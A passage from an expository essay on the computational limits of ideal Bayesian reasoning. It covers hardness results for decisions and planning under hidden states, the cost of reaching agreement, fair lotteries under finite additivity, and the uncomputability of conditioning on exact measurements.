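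Liu represents the process as a circuit, in effect a short program, that takes the state of the firm and a string of random bits and outputs a signal. Running the program once is quick, but the likelihood of a signal for a given state is the fraction of random strings that produce it, and with 100 random bits there are about 10^30 strings to check. There are few states and actions, and these stay fixed, as do the prior and utilities. Only the description of the process and the signal vary, so whether a method is tractable depends on how its running time grows with their combined length.

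The investor is also uncertain about the random bits, so the full state space would still be enormous, but Liu keeps the number of states that affect the payoff small.

In the simplest case, the firm is equally likely to be sound or weak. The right action is to buy a sound firm or pass on a weak one. It pays 2 and the wrong action pays 1, so the ideal agent buys when the probability that the firm is sound is above one half.

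### Why the exact choice is hard

Liu's first theorem assumes that no tractable method solves the majority problem, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. On that assumption, a tractable method can make the ideal choice for every process and every signal only if one action is best in every state. An agent with such an action can take it without looking at the signal, but no action is best for the investor in every state.

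The proof turns formulas into companies. Suppose a firm publishes either an upbeat report or a cautious one, and the random bits assign truth values to the propositions of some formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, a sound firm publishes the upbeat report with probability 3/4 and a weak one with probability 1/4. If it makes the formula false, these two probabilities are swapped. When z is the fraction of assignments that make the formula true, the likelihoods are

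P(upbeat | sound) = 1/4 + z/2

P(upbeat | weak) = 3/4 − z/2

The two states are equally likely and these likelihoods sum to 1, so after an upbeat report the probability that the firm is sound is also 1/4 + z/2. This is above one half exactly when z is. For the earlier formula that eleven of sixteen assignments make true, it is 19/32, and the investor should buy. A method that always made the ideal choice would therefore solve the majority problem. (If z is exactly one half, both actions are ideal, so Liu's full construction shifts the probabilities slightly to rule out ties.)

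The difficulty here comes from the precision that an exact choice can require, not from a long list of signals, since only two reports are possible. With 100 propositions, one more satisfying assignment raises the probability that the firm is sound by 2^−101, and this can change which action is ideal. But in such a close case, the wrong action barely lowers the investor's expected payoff, so she might reasonably settle for an approximate method.

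### A guarantee after every signal

Suppose the investor wants to guarantee herself a certain share of the best expected payoff, whichever report appears. If she always buys, she gets 2 from a sound firm and 1 from a weak one, so she always gets at least half of the best payoff. Liu proves that no tractable deterministic method can guarantee more than half for every process, unless satisfiability is tractable.

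To see why, take two formulas, F and G. A sound firm picks a random assignment and publishes the upbeat report only if F is true under it, while a weak firm does the same with G. If F can be made true and G can't, an upbeat report proves that the firm is sound. Passing would then earn exactly half of the best payoff, so a method that guarantees more than half must buy. The method must pass if only G can be made true.

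We can therefore use the method's choice to decide which formula to discard. If it buys, it can't be that only G has a solution, so we discard G. If it passes, we discard F by the same reasoning. As long as at least one of the two formulas has a solution, the one we keep has a solution.

This is enough to solve any formula one proposition at a time, as in Dagum and Luby's proof. Let F be the formula with the first proposition set to true and G the formula with it set to false. We keep whichever one the method chooses, then split it on the second proposition, and so on. With 100 propositions, the upbeat report may have a probability of only 2^−100 in some rounds, but the guarantee still applies.

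Tossing a coin improves the guarantee. An investor who buys on heads and passes on tails has an expected payoff of 1.5 in either state, which is at least three quarters of the best possible. Liu argues that if satisfiability has no fast randomised method, an adapted version of the proof shows that no fast randomised method can guarantee more than three quarters. The coin toss helps because it hedges between the two states, but the investor still learns nothing from the report.

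### Doing well on average

An investor who reads many reports may not mind a bad decision after a very rare report, as long as her average payoff over all possible reports is good. If she always buys, she averages 1.5. Even an agent who knew the state of every firm would average only 2, so she can ignore the report and still earn at least three quarters of the ideal agent's average.

Liu proves that no tractable method, deterministic or randomised, can guarantee a larger share for every process. This result needs a stronger assumption, which implies that no fast randomised method can decide whether two programs that print random outputs have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones. Several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of problems in the same class.

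In the proof, a sound firm publishes the output of one program and a weak firm publishes the output of the other. If the two output distributions hardly overlap, the report nearly reveals the firm's condition. The ideal agent's average payoff is then close to 2, so a method that guarantees 90% of that averages about 1.8. If the distributions are nearly the same, the report is almost useless, and no method can average much more than 1.5. We could tell which case we were in by running the method on simulated reports and averaging its payoffs.

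The firms in this proof can publish exponentially many different reports. If the number of possible reports is small, sampling works. The investor runs the process N times for a sound firm and N times for a weak one. When the real report arrives, she counts how often it appeared in each batch and acts on the counts. If K is the number of possible reports, then for the payoffs in this example, she gets at least a share c of the ideal average, with a probability of failure of at most δ, as long as

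N ≥ (16/9) × (K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (1 − c)²

For a share of 95% and a failure probability of 5%, the numbers are as follows.

| Possible reports | Simulated reports needed for each state |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,600 |
| 1,000 | about 500,000 |
| 2^30 | about 5 × 10^11 |

With two possible reports, then, it is easy to do well on average but hard to guarantee doing well after each report. A report with probability 2^−100 will almost certainly never turn up in the simulations, but it has almost no effect on the average. Liu conjectures, but does not prove, that a method without randomness could do as well when there are few signals.

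These are all worst-case results. Liu acknowledges that some processes may have easily computed likelihoods, and the proofs give no reason to think that ordinary accounting produces hard ones. A company might deliberately make its disclosures hard to interpret, but Liu leaves that possibility for future work. The paper is a preprint from August 2026 that other researchers have had little time to check, although the two-state arguments are short enough to verify by hand.

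### Planning over many steps

Unlike the investor, who makes only one decision, an agent that acts repeatedly also has to allow for what it will learn later. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in one of finitely many states and the agent chooses an action. The state then changes at random, with known probabilities, and the agent receives a reward and a signal that may reveal only part of the new state.

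Planning is tractable if the agent can see the state. The agent finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses the results to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. With 1,000 states, two actions and thirty steps, it evaluates 60,000 combinations of state, action and step. If the state is hidden, the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, a thirty-step plan may have to specify an action for each of about a billion histories.

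Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning with hidden states over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, however long the program takes. It contains both satisfiability and the majority problem. Its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, resemble games. In one, two players take turns setting the propositions of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false, and the problem is to decide who can force a win. Planning is similar, but the planner's choices alternate with chance events instead of an opponent's moves.

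The difficulty lies in looking ahead through everything the agent might observe, not in updating. If the POMDP lists its probabilities in tables, the agent can update its probabilities for 1,000 states after each signal with about a million multiplications. Considering only plans with short descriptions makes looking ahead somewhat easier, but still not tractable. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, computing the expected reward of one such plan is PP-complete, like the majority problem. Finding the best short plan is thought to be harder still, for the same reason that it is harder for the doctor to find the most likely values of only some propositions.

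Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become uncomputable. Take an agent that receives no observations and wants to reach some goal with a probability above 0.9. Its plan is a list of actions. A program can try every possible list, shortest first, and calculate exactly how likely each is to succeed. It will find a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever. According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether such a plan exists. POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps are therefore undecidable in general.

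If the agent has two actions and at most thirty steps, there are about two billion lists of actions to try, so the search always stops. Without a limit on steps, there are still finitely many hidden states, but the agent may come to hold infinitely many different sets of probabilities for them, so it can't simply make a table with the best action for each set.

An approximate answer may still be computable. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The rewards after step 66 then add up to less than 0.01, so an agent that plans 66 steps ahead gets within 0.01 of the best possible total. The calculation ends, though it may take impossibly long. Limiting the agent's memory can also make a problem decidable. An example is the problem of deciding whether an agent with a small memory can reach a goal with a probability as close to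 1 as we like. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that this problem is NP-complete.

### Learning from other people's opinions

Other people's opinions are also signals, produced partly by those people's own reasoning. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) analyses a model in which the world is in one of two states and each member of a group has private evidence about which. In every round, each member announces which state they think is more likely. Members hear only the people they are connected to and update on what they hear.

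The first two rounds are easy. In the first, each announcement reveals the speaker's private evidence, and in the second, each listener adds up the evidence they have heard. After that, a listener has to work out what the speakers have learned from people the listener can't hear.

To prove that this can be hard, the authors used an observer who listens to many go-betweens. Each go-between has heard two sources and says "yes" exactly when at least one of them had positive evidence. If all the go-betweens say "yes", the observer has to judge how many sources had positive evidence, knowing only that every pair includes at least one. This is the same structure as in the two-layer networks of coins described earlier. For some arrangements of pairs, nearly all the sources must have had positive evidence, whereas for others the number is probably lower. It is NP-hard to tell these arrangements apart.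 The authors chose the strength of the evidence so that the observer should be almost certain of one state in the first case and of the other state in the second. A rough estimate of the correct probability is therefore as hard to find as the exact value.

Hązła and colleagues later proved, in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), that over more rounds the problem is as hard as planning with hidden states. Their 2017 paper describes a general method that goes through every combination of private evidence and eliminates those that conflict with the announcements. When the evidence is yes-or-no, each additional member roughly quadruples the running time.

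The problem is tractable in some groups, such as those in which each person hears everyone who influences the speakers they hear. Hązła and colleagues also point out that the hard cases in their first proof require combinations of evidence that are exponentially unlikely. These hardness results are also worst-case, so they don't show that a typical jury or committee faces a calculation this hard.

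### How long it takes to agree

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents who start with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If each agent's probability for a proposition is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. The agents can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities.

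One might expect the conversation to take longer when the agents have more to know. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that it doesn't have to. For the two agents to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. To agree to within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4, for example, 64 messages are enough, no matter how many states there are.

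The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates, taken over the prior. When Alice announces her probability, Bob combines it with his own evidence, and the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. So as long as their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, because no probability does, so within 1/(δε²) messages the probability of a gap larger than ε must fall below δ.

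In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice puts it at 90%. If both are ideal agents with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob to raise his probability to 90%, on average, once he hears hers, but real arguments don't go like this.

Aaronson's bound is compatible with the hardness of group inference because a short conversation may still require an enormous amount of calculation. The bound extends to larger groups, where the number of messages depends on the group's size and connections but not on the number of states. To limit the calculation for two agents, Aaronson has them add random noise to their messages. Small errors in their estimates then no longer matter, so the agents can estimate their probabilities by sampling. For agreement to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of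 states, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 1/4, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 262,144, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical.

The procedure also assumes that the agents can quickly draw sample states that fit what they already know, which is often infeasible when the evidence is rare. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) makes a similar point about calculating the probabilities the agents announce. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions two agents can reach agreement using a feasible amount of computation.

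Agents who only need to choose an action might announce the action they favour instead of a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that this kind of conversation can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that need little communication.

Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example with two independent random bits. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin to decide whether to cover their fruit trees, and both are asked the probability that they made different choices. Each knows only their own toss, so both answer one half. They agree immediately and learn nothing by repeating their answers, although either could settle the question by telling the other the result of their own toss.

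## A fair lottery over all the natural numbers

A fair lottery over the natural numbers has one ticket for each number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every ticket has the same probability of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* is named after a version by the philosophers Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong, in which God draws the ticket and the winner receives eternal salvation. No agent whose probabilities are countably additive can believe that a lottery is fair in this way.

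Suppose each ticket has probability p. If p is above zero, even finite additivity fails. If p were one in a million, for example, the first two million tickets would have a total probability of 2. So p must be 0. But then, by countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is 0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0, and it has to be 1. Wenmackers (2023) points out in *Uniform probability in cosmology* that no real value of p works.

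Besides ruling out perfect equality, countable additivity forces the agent to be at least 99% confident that the winning number is below some limit, even though only finitely many tickets are below it and infinitely many are above. The probabilities of the individual tickets add up to 1, so some finite set of them must add up to at least 0.99.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought this unreasonable. The axioms let an agent consider finitely many tickets equally probable, or some more probable than others, but if there are infinitely many, countable additivity requires some to be more probable than others. De Finetti therefore kept finite additivity and dropped countable additivity. Each ticket can then have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1.

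### What finite additivity costs

If every ticket has probability 0, so does every finite batch of tickets. McCall and Armstrong's version includes a choice between tickets 1 to 100 and tickets 101 to 1,000,000. The second batch has 9,999 times as many tickets, but an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer it, because both batches have probability 0. The agent also can't conditionalise on the winning number being at most 10, because the formula would divide by zero. It would have to hold conditional probabilities as separate beliefs to reach the natural answer of one tenth for each of those tickets.

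A worse problem appears when we combine the fair lottery with an ordinary one. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they draw a number from the fair lottery. If it lands tails, they toss another fair coin until it lands heads and use the number of tosses, so that the number n has probability 1/2^n. They then announce the number but not how they got it. For any number n, the agent's new probability for heads is

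P(heads | n) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2^n) = 0

The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads, but it knows that it will become certain of tails whichever number it hears. Probability theorists call this a failure of conglomerability, because the probability of heads lies outside the range of its probabilities conditional on each number, even though one of the numbers must come up. The agent would pay $50 now for a ticket worth $100 if the first coin landed heads, but it would give the ticket away for nothing after hearing any number.

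This can't happen under countable additivity. As Wenmackers explains, countable additivity implies that the probability of heads is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the numbers. In the example, the number n has probability 1/2^(n+1), and these weights add up to only 1/2. The agent assigns the other half of its probability to the set of all numbers but not to any single number.

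### Probabilities that nobody can write down

Fairness and finite additivity together give probability 0 to every finite set and probability 1 to every cofinite set, meaning a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. They don't determine the probability of drawing an even number. A natural way to assign one is to take the fraction of the numbers from 1 to n that are even and find its limit as n grows. The limit is 1/2, and for multiples of 20 it is 1/20. Number theorists call this limit the natural density of a set.

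Some sets have no natural density. Numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 9, 11/19 of those up to 19, and 1/9 again of those up to 99. Their share keeps rising and falling forever, with peaks that approach 5/9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two sets have densities but their overlap doesn't. The first set contains the odd numbers, and the second contains every number n for which n plus its number of digits is even. Both have density 1/2, but their overlap consists of the odd numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share never settles. An agent that relied on densities could therefore have a probability for each of two events but none for the event that both occur.

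De Finetti's coherence theorem implies that an agent whose bets on some events don't expose it to a sure loss can fill the gaps by extending its probabilities to all events without breaking finite additivity. The theorem doesn't give a method for doing this. Lopez-Wild cites a proof by Michael Nielsen that De Finetti's theorem is equivalent to the Hahn-Banach theorem, a result about extending functions. Mathematicians can't prove the Hahn-Banach theorem without some form of the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, but gives no rule for picking.

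*Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers, 2010) shows that every proof that such a lottery exists must use the axiom of choice, not just the known one. Suppose a finitely additive probability assigns a value to every set of natural numbers, and 0 to each single number. Take any infinite set, such as {3, 7, 20, 45, ...}, and use its members to cut the number line into blocks: 3 to 6, 7 to 19, 20 to 44 and so on. Keep every other block, starting with the first. Call the original set heavy if the kept blocks together have a probability above one half, and light otherwise.

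Deleting the 3 from the original set swaps the kept and dropped blocks, except that the numbers 3 to 6 are now in neither group. Any finite set of numbers has probability 0, so the probabilities of the old kept blocks and the new ones add up to 1. The deletion therefore makes a heavy set light and a light set heavy. (Lauwers treats the case of exactly one half separately.) So no infinite set has only heavy infinite subsets or only light ones. But Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that a classification of infinite sets with this property cannot be proved to exist without the axiom of choice.

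Nobody can write down a rule and prove, without the axiom of choice, that it gives every set of natural numbers a probability in the fair lottery. The axiom guarantees that many such assignments exist, but they disagree. According to Lauwers, the set of numbers whose first digit is 1 can have any probability from 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the assignment. His earlier note, *The uniform distributions puzzle* (2009), used this kind of result to question the practical relevance of uniform probabilities on the natural numbers.

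### What a program can compute

Lopez-Wild argues that a bounded reasoner could not use such probabilities even if someone supplied them, because probabilities that a program can compute must be countably additive. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024, and *Philosophy of Science* published a version in 2026.

The theorem requires a single program that, given any event, computes its probability to any requested accuracy. The earlier definition of a computable distribution is too weak, because it only requires each event to have a computable probability. The axiom of choice also yields finitely additive probabilities that assign 0 or 1 to every set of numbers, and 0 to every finite set. Both values are computable, but there may be no way to work out which one a given set has.

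A program can't read an infinite set all at once, so suppose it learns about the set by checking whether individual numbers, such as 17, are in it. The proof for the fair lottery then takes only a few lines.

1. Give the program the set of all natural numbers and request an accuracy of 1/4. The correct probability is 1, so the program must stop after finitely many questions with an answer of at least 3/4. Every reply it has received is "yes".
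2. Let m be the largest number it asked about, and now give it the finite set {1, 2, ..., m}. The program gets the same replies as before, so it gives the same answer.
3. The finite set has probability 0, so a correct answer would be at most 1/4. The program is wrong about at least one of the two sets.

More memory or time wouldn't help, because the program has to stop at some point, and some finite set always agrees with everything it has read by then.

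The same argument applies to any probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. Let c be 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of the single numbers. If we request an accuracy of c/3, the program's answer for the set of all numbers is at least 1 − c/3. The finite set {1, 2, ..., m} has probability at most 1 − c, so a correct answer for it is at most 1 − 2c/3. No single answer satisfies both bounds unless c is 0. If c is 0, the probabilities are countably additive, by the same reasoning we used earlier to show that the probability of an even-numbered toss is exactly 1/3.

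It also doesn't help to give the program the source code of another program that decides membership, instead of letting it ask questions one at a time. For any program, we can form the set of numbers n such that the program is still running after n steps. If the program never stops, this set contains every natural number and has probability 1, and if it stops, the set is finite and has probability 0. A program that could compute the fair lottery's probabilities from source code would therefore solve the halting problem.

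Countably additive probabilities can avoid this trap because some finite set of numbers has almost all the probability, as in the earlier coin example. In the fair lottery, every finite set of numbers has probability zero.

### Events with short descriptions

An agent can avoid the theorem if it never considers arbitrary sets. Suppose it has opinions only about finite and cofinite sets, each given as a finite description such as "3, 8 and 20" or "every number except 3, 8 and 20". The rule "0 if finite, 1 if cofinite" is trivial to compute, since a program only has to check whether the description contains "every number except". The rule is finitely additive because two cofinite sets always overlap, so at most one of several mutually exclusive events can be cofinite. It is not countably additive, because each single number has probability 0 but all of them together have probability 1.

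This agent does not assign a probability to the set of even numbers, but we can extend its probabilities to repeating patterns. We describe a pattern by its length k and the remainders it includes, as in "numbers that leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 6". A pattern that includes j of the k remainders gets probability j/k, so the multiples of k get 1/k. If we combine patterns with "and", "or" or "not", the result is another repeating pattern, and school arithmetic gives its probability. We can also allow finitely many exceptions to a pattern without changing its probability. This covers single tickets again, each with probability 0.

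Countable additivity fails here even without the single tickets. Let the nth group be the numbers that leave the same remainder as n when divided by 3ⁿ. Every natural number n belongs to the nth group, so the groups cover all the numbers, but their probabilities are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. If we remove from each group the numbers in earlier groups, the groups no longer overlap and are still repeating patterns, but their total probability is still at most 1/2.

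A bounded reasoner can therefore believe in a fair infinite lottery and calculate with it if it considers only events of this kind. Calculation becomes a problem when the reasoner's language can also describe events such as "the numbers n for which this program is still running after n steps".

The theorem in the preprint is worded too broadly to allow for this. It covers every countably generated algebra, which means any family of events built up from a countable list and closed under "and", "or" and "not". The finite and cofinite sets are such a family. The mistake seems to come from how the preprint presents events to the program. The program receives an endless list of facts rather than replies about single numbers. Each fact has the form "the event contains all of B" or "the event lies inside B", where B can be any finite or cofinite set.

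The proof needs the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on to approach the set of all natural numbers. Every listed fact about the full set must therefore be true of the finite sets from some point on, as the preprint claims in its twelfth footnote. But "the event contains every number other than 1" is true of the full set and of none of the finite sets. A program that reads such a list can wait for a fact like this and then correctly answer 1. If the event is finite, a fact such as "the event lies inside {1, 2, ..., 50}" eventually appears, and the program can answer 0.

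The conclusion still holds for probabilities that cover all sets of numbers, but it needs a different example, such as the even numbers. The even numbers contain no cofinite set and lie inside no finite set, so each fact on their list only establishes that some finite collection of numbers is in the event, or that some finite collection is out. At any point, the facts the program has read also fit some finite set, which has probability 0, and some cofinite set, which has probability 1, so no answer is within 1/4 of both probabilities.

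Lopez-Wild presents the theorem as an example of what computability can contribute to the study of bounded reasoners, and *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) also recommends computable probability as a model of such reasoners. Lopez-Wild concludes that a bounded agent's probabilities must be countably additive to be coherent, so finite additivity alone is not a norm for such an agent. But this affects the old dispute less than it seems to. De Finetti denied only that coherence requires countable additivity, and he could accept that no program that assigns probabilities to all sets of numbers violates it. Even a simple program can violate it on a smaller family of events, such as repeating patterns.

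### Limits of finite lotteries

The physicist E. T. Jaynes blamed the paradox on starting with an infinite set. In his view, an infinite set makes sense in probability theory only as the limit of a definite sequence of finite sets. He argued for solving the problem for n tickets first and then letting n grow.

This explains the example with the hidden coin. Suppose that after heads the number comes from a fair lottery with n tickets, while the procedure after tails stays the same. The table shows the probability of heads after each announcement.

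| Number announced | 1,000 tickets | 1,000,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

With finitely many tickets, a low number is evidence for tails and a high number is evidence for heads, and the probability of heads after the announcement averages exactly 1/2. Adding tickets moves the dividing line between low and high numbers up. As the lottery grows, the probability of heads given any fixed number goes to 0, but if the coin lands heads, the announced number is almost always above the dividing line. In the infinite lottery, we take the limit separately for each number, so no number is evidence for heads.

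A drawback of the rule, as Jaynes himself stated, is that the answer depends on the sequence of finite sets. If we add tickets in the usual order, the probability of an even number approaches 1/2. If we instead add two odd tickets for each even one, in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, we still add every ticket eventually, but the probability approaches 1/3. Other orders can give any answer between 0 and 1. Wenmackers grants that the usual order is natural and simple but insists that it is a choice. Choosing an order also doesn't restore countable additivity, since the usual order gives natural density, which assigns each ticket probability 0 and leaves some sets without a probability.

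Jaynes didn't consider this an objection, because he thought that a question with no definite limit has no definite answer. The choice of order is more troublesome when the subject doesn't supply one. Some models of cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion that may have followed the Big Bang, produce infinitely many separate "pocket universes". Physicists have no agreed order in which to count them when asking how likely a pocket universe is to have some feature. Wenmackers connects this difficulty, known as the measure problem, to the fair lottery.

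### Infinitesimal probabilities and Norton's chances

Another response is to make the probability of each ticket infinitesimal, which means greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. There are consistent number systems that include such quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Wenmackers and Leon Horsten in which every ticket has the same infinitesimal probability and every set of tickets has a probability. Tickets 101 to 1,000,000 are then 9,999 times as probable as tickets 1 to 100, as they should be, and the agent can conditionalise on the winning number being at most 10. Countable additivity fails in its usual form, but a related rule for adding infinitely many probabilities replaces it.

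Infinitesimals don't make the probabilities any easier to write down. If we round each one to the nearest real number, we get a finitely additive probability for every set, with 0 for each ticket, so Lauwers's theorem applies again. The earlier proof about finite sets also shows that no program can find these rounded probabilities. The usual constructions rely on a free ultrafilter, which is another product of the axiom of choice, and the probability of drawing an even number is exactly 1/2 with some ultrafilters and infinitesimally less with others.

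The philosopher John Norton gives up additive probability instead. He starts from the idea that relabelling the tickets shouldn't change the chance of any set of tickets. We can relabel the multiples of 4 as the even numbers and all the other numbers as the odd numbers, so the multiples of 4 must have the same chance as the even numbers. In general, all infinite sets that leave out infinitely many numbers must have the same chance.

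No additive probability can satisfy this. Suppose the numbers are divided into three groups by their remainders after division by 3. All three groups have the same chance, so an additive probability would give each 1/3. Any two groups combined must also have that same chance, but an additive probability would give them 2/3. Norton's calculus therefore uses ranked chances that don't add like probabilities. A finite set is less likely the fewer numbers it contains, an infinite set that leaves out infinitely many numbers is as likely as not, and a set that leaves out only finitely many is more likely the fewer it leaves out.

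These chances are easy to write down, unlike the finitely additive probabilities, but they give the agent much less information. It can't prefer a bet on the even numbers to a bet on the multiples of 4, even though every number that wins the second bet also wins the first. To apply the ranking, the agent also has to know whether a set is finite, and it can't find that out by checking whether finitely many numbers are in the set.

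### Whether the axiom is more than a convenience

According to Lopez-Wild, Andrey Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became standard, introduced countable additivity as a mathematical expedient. Mathematicians have relied on it ever since, for instance to prove theorems about how beliefs converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. Its usefulness in proofs doesn't show that an agent who violates it is irrational.

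The betting argument that seems to fill the gap takes infinitely many bets, whereas the sure losses in de Finetti's own theory come from finitely many. An agent that gives every ticket probability 0 places no value on the right to receive $1 if a particular ticket wins, so it would give that right away. It is certain to lose $1 if it gives away one such right for every ticket, but if it gives away only finitely many, it loses nothing unless one of those tickets wins.

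Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, finds a better reason for de Finetti's refusal to count infinitely many bets than the convenience of protecting his conclusion. De Finetti thought of coherence as a kind of consistency and often called its requirements logical. He thought countable additivity went further than such a requirement can, because it forbids an agent to treat all the tickets alike. On Howson's account, that is also why de Finetti rejected the betting argument.

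Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a classic source for expected utility theory, followed de Finetti in treating countable additivity as a special assumption to add where needed. Yang Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, finds Savage's reasons inconclusive. (This is not the Liu who studied the investor's choice.) One of Savage's reasons was that no countably additive probability can extend the ordinary notion of length to every set of points on a line. Liu replies that whether this is true depends on which further axioms of set theory one accepts.

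The other reason was the fair lottery. Liu asks why a rational decision maker should have to allow a uniform distribution over the integers. It would take a further argument to turn open-mindedness and symmetry from attractive ideals into requirements on choice. Few people have ever been in a position to treat all numbers alike. Liu contrasts 1729 with 2^77,232,917 − 1, the largest known prime when he was writing, which has 23,249,425 digits and would fill about 6,685 sheets of paper. It is hard to imagine a procedure that would have been equally likely to pick either number. Liu cites Howson and Peter Urbach, who argued that any actual selection process would favour numbers early in the sequence.

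This is a good reason to doubt that an agent needs the fair lottery as a model of any real draw. It doesn't quite answer de Finetti, who wanted to permit, not require, the opinion that all the tickets are equally probable. An agent that knows how someone will pick the number has evidence that favours low numbers, and countably additive probabilities suit it well. Under the axiom, an agent that knows nothing about the selection must still be 99% confident that the number is below some limit, but nothing in its evidence determines that limit.

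## Updating on an exact measurement

Agents whose probabilities are countably additive also have to deal with events of probability zero. Suppose the fruit grower reads a thermometer each evening to judge the chance of frost. If the temperature can take any value in a range, and no exact value is more probable than another, then each has probability 0. Conditionalisation divides by the probability of the evidence, so it is undefined when the evidence is that the temperature is exactly 4 °C, to infinitely many decimal places.

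A thermometer that displays finitely many digits doesn't cause this problem. If it shows 4.0 and drops the remaining digits, the temperature is between 4.0 and 4.1, a range with positive probability. Suppose frost has a prior probability of 0.20. Before a frost, the evening temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 °C. On other evenings it is between 0 and 20 °C, with a density of t/200 at temperature t, so warmer values are more likely.

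| Display | Temperature | Probability of frost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 0.526 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 0.552 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 to 4.01 | 0.555 |

Each row takes one division, and the results approach 5/9. Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, define the probability given an exact value as this kind of limit:

P(A | X = x) = limit of P(A and X is in Bₙ) / P(X is in Bₙ)

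Here Bₙ is the set of values that share their first n digits with x.

The limit can depend on how the evidence narrows. Suppose two people each pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and we learn that the numbers are equal. If we learn this as the limit of "their difference is close to 0", the probability that the numbers are above one half is 1/2. If we learn it as the limit of "their ratio is close to 1", the probability is 3/4, because a given ratio allows larger numbers to be further apart. *On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) uses a condition due to the statistician Tue Tjur, under which every reasonable way of narrowing gives the same answer. Under mild assumptions, this condition holds for every reading exactly when there is one way to make the conditional probabilities vary continuously with the reading. Kolmogorov's general definition avoids limits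 by fixing the conditional probabilities for all readings together. But it allows them to take any value on a set of readings with total probability 0, so it doesn't determine the probabilities given a single reading that itself has probability 0.

### Why no general method exists

A joint distribution gives the probabilities for two quantities together. It is computable if a program can draw random pairs from it to any requested number of digits. Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that for some computable joint distributions, no program can compute the distribution of one quantity given the exact value of the other. They were interested in probabilistic programming languages, in which a user writes a program that generates random data and the software tries to work out the updated probabilities.

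No single method can handle every joint distribution. Suppose a billionth of the probability in the grower's prior is moved onto the single case "exactly 4 °C, followed by frost". Exactly 4 °C had probability 0 before, so all of its probability now comes from the added case, and frost is certain given that reading. A description of the prior that is accurate only to within a billionth doesn't show the change. However accurate a finite description is, a change too small for it to show can produce any answer.

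Ackerman and colleagues prove a stronger result about programs that read descriptions of joint distributions and never make a false claim about the conditional probabilities. Given any such program, any computable distribution and any computable reading, they can write a new description of the same distribution from which the program never extracts any information about the answer.

This still leaves open whether each distribution has some program of its own that works. The next two constructions show that some have none.

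### A limit that no program can compute

Bauwens and colleagues give the simpler construction, which needs a computable sequence of fractions that rises to an uncomputable limit. We can build one from the event H in the earlier coin example, whose uncomputable probability is the sum of 1/2^k over all programs k that eventually stop. Let aₙ be the same sum over those of the first n programs that stop within n steps. A program can compute every aₙ, and their limit α is the probability of H.

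Suppose we draw X and Y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then look for the first n for which aₙ is above Y. If such an n exists and X is below 1/2^n, we add 1/2^n to X. Otherwise, we leave X unchanged. The joint distribution of the resulting X and Y is computable, because a program computing X to within 1/2^m can ignore all the terms after aₘ, which change X by less than 1/2^m.

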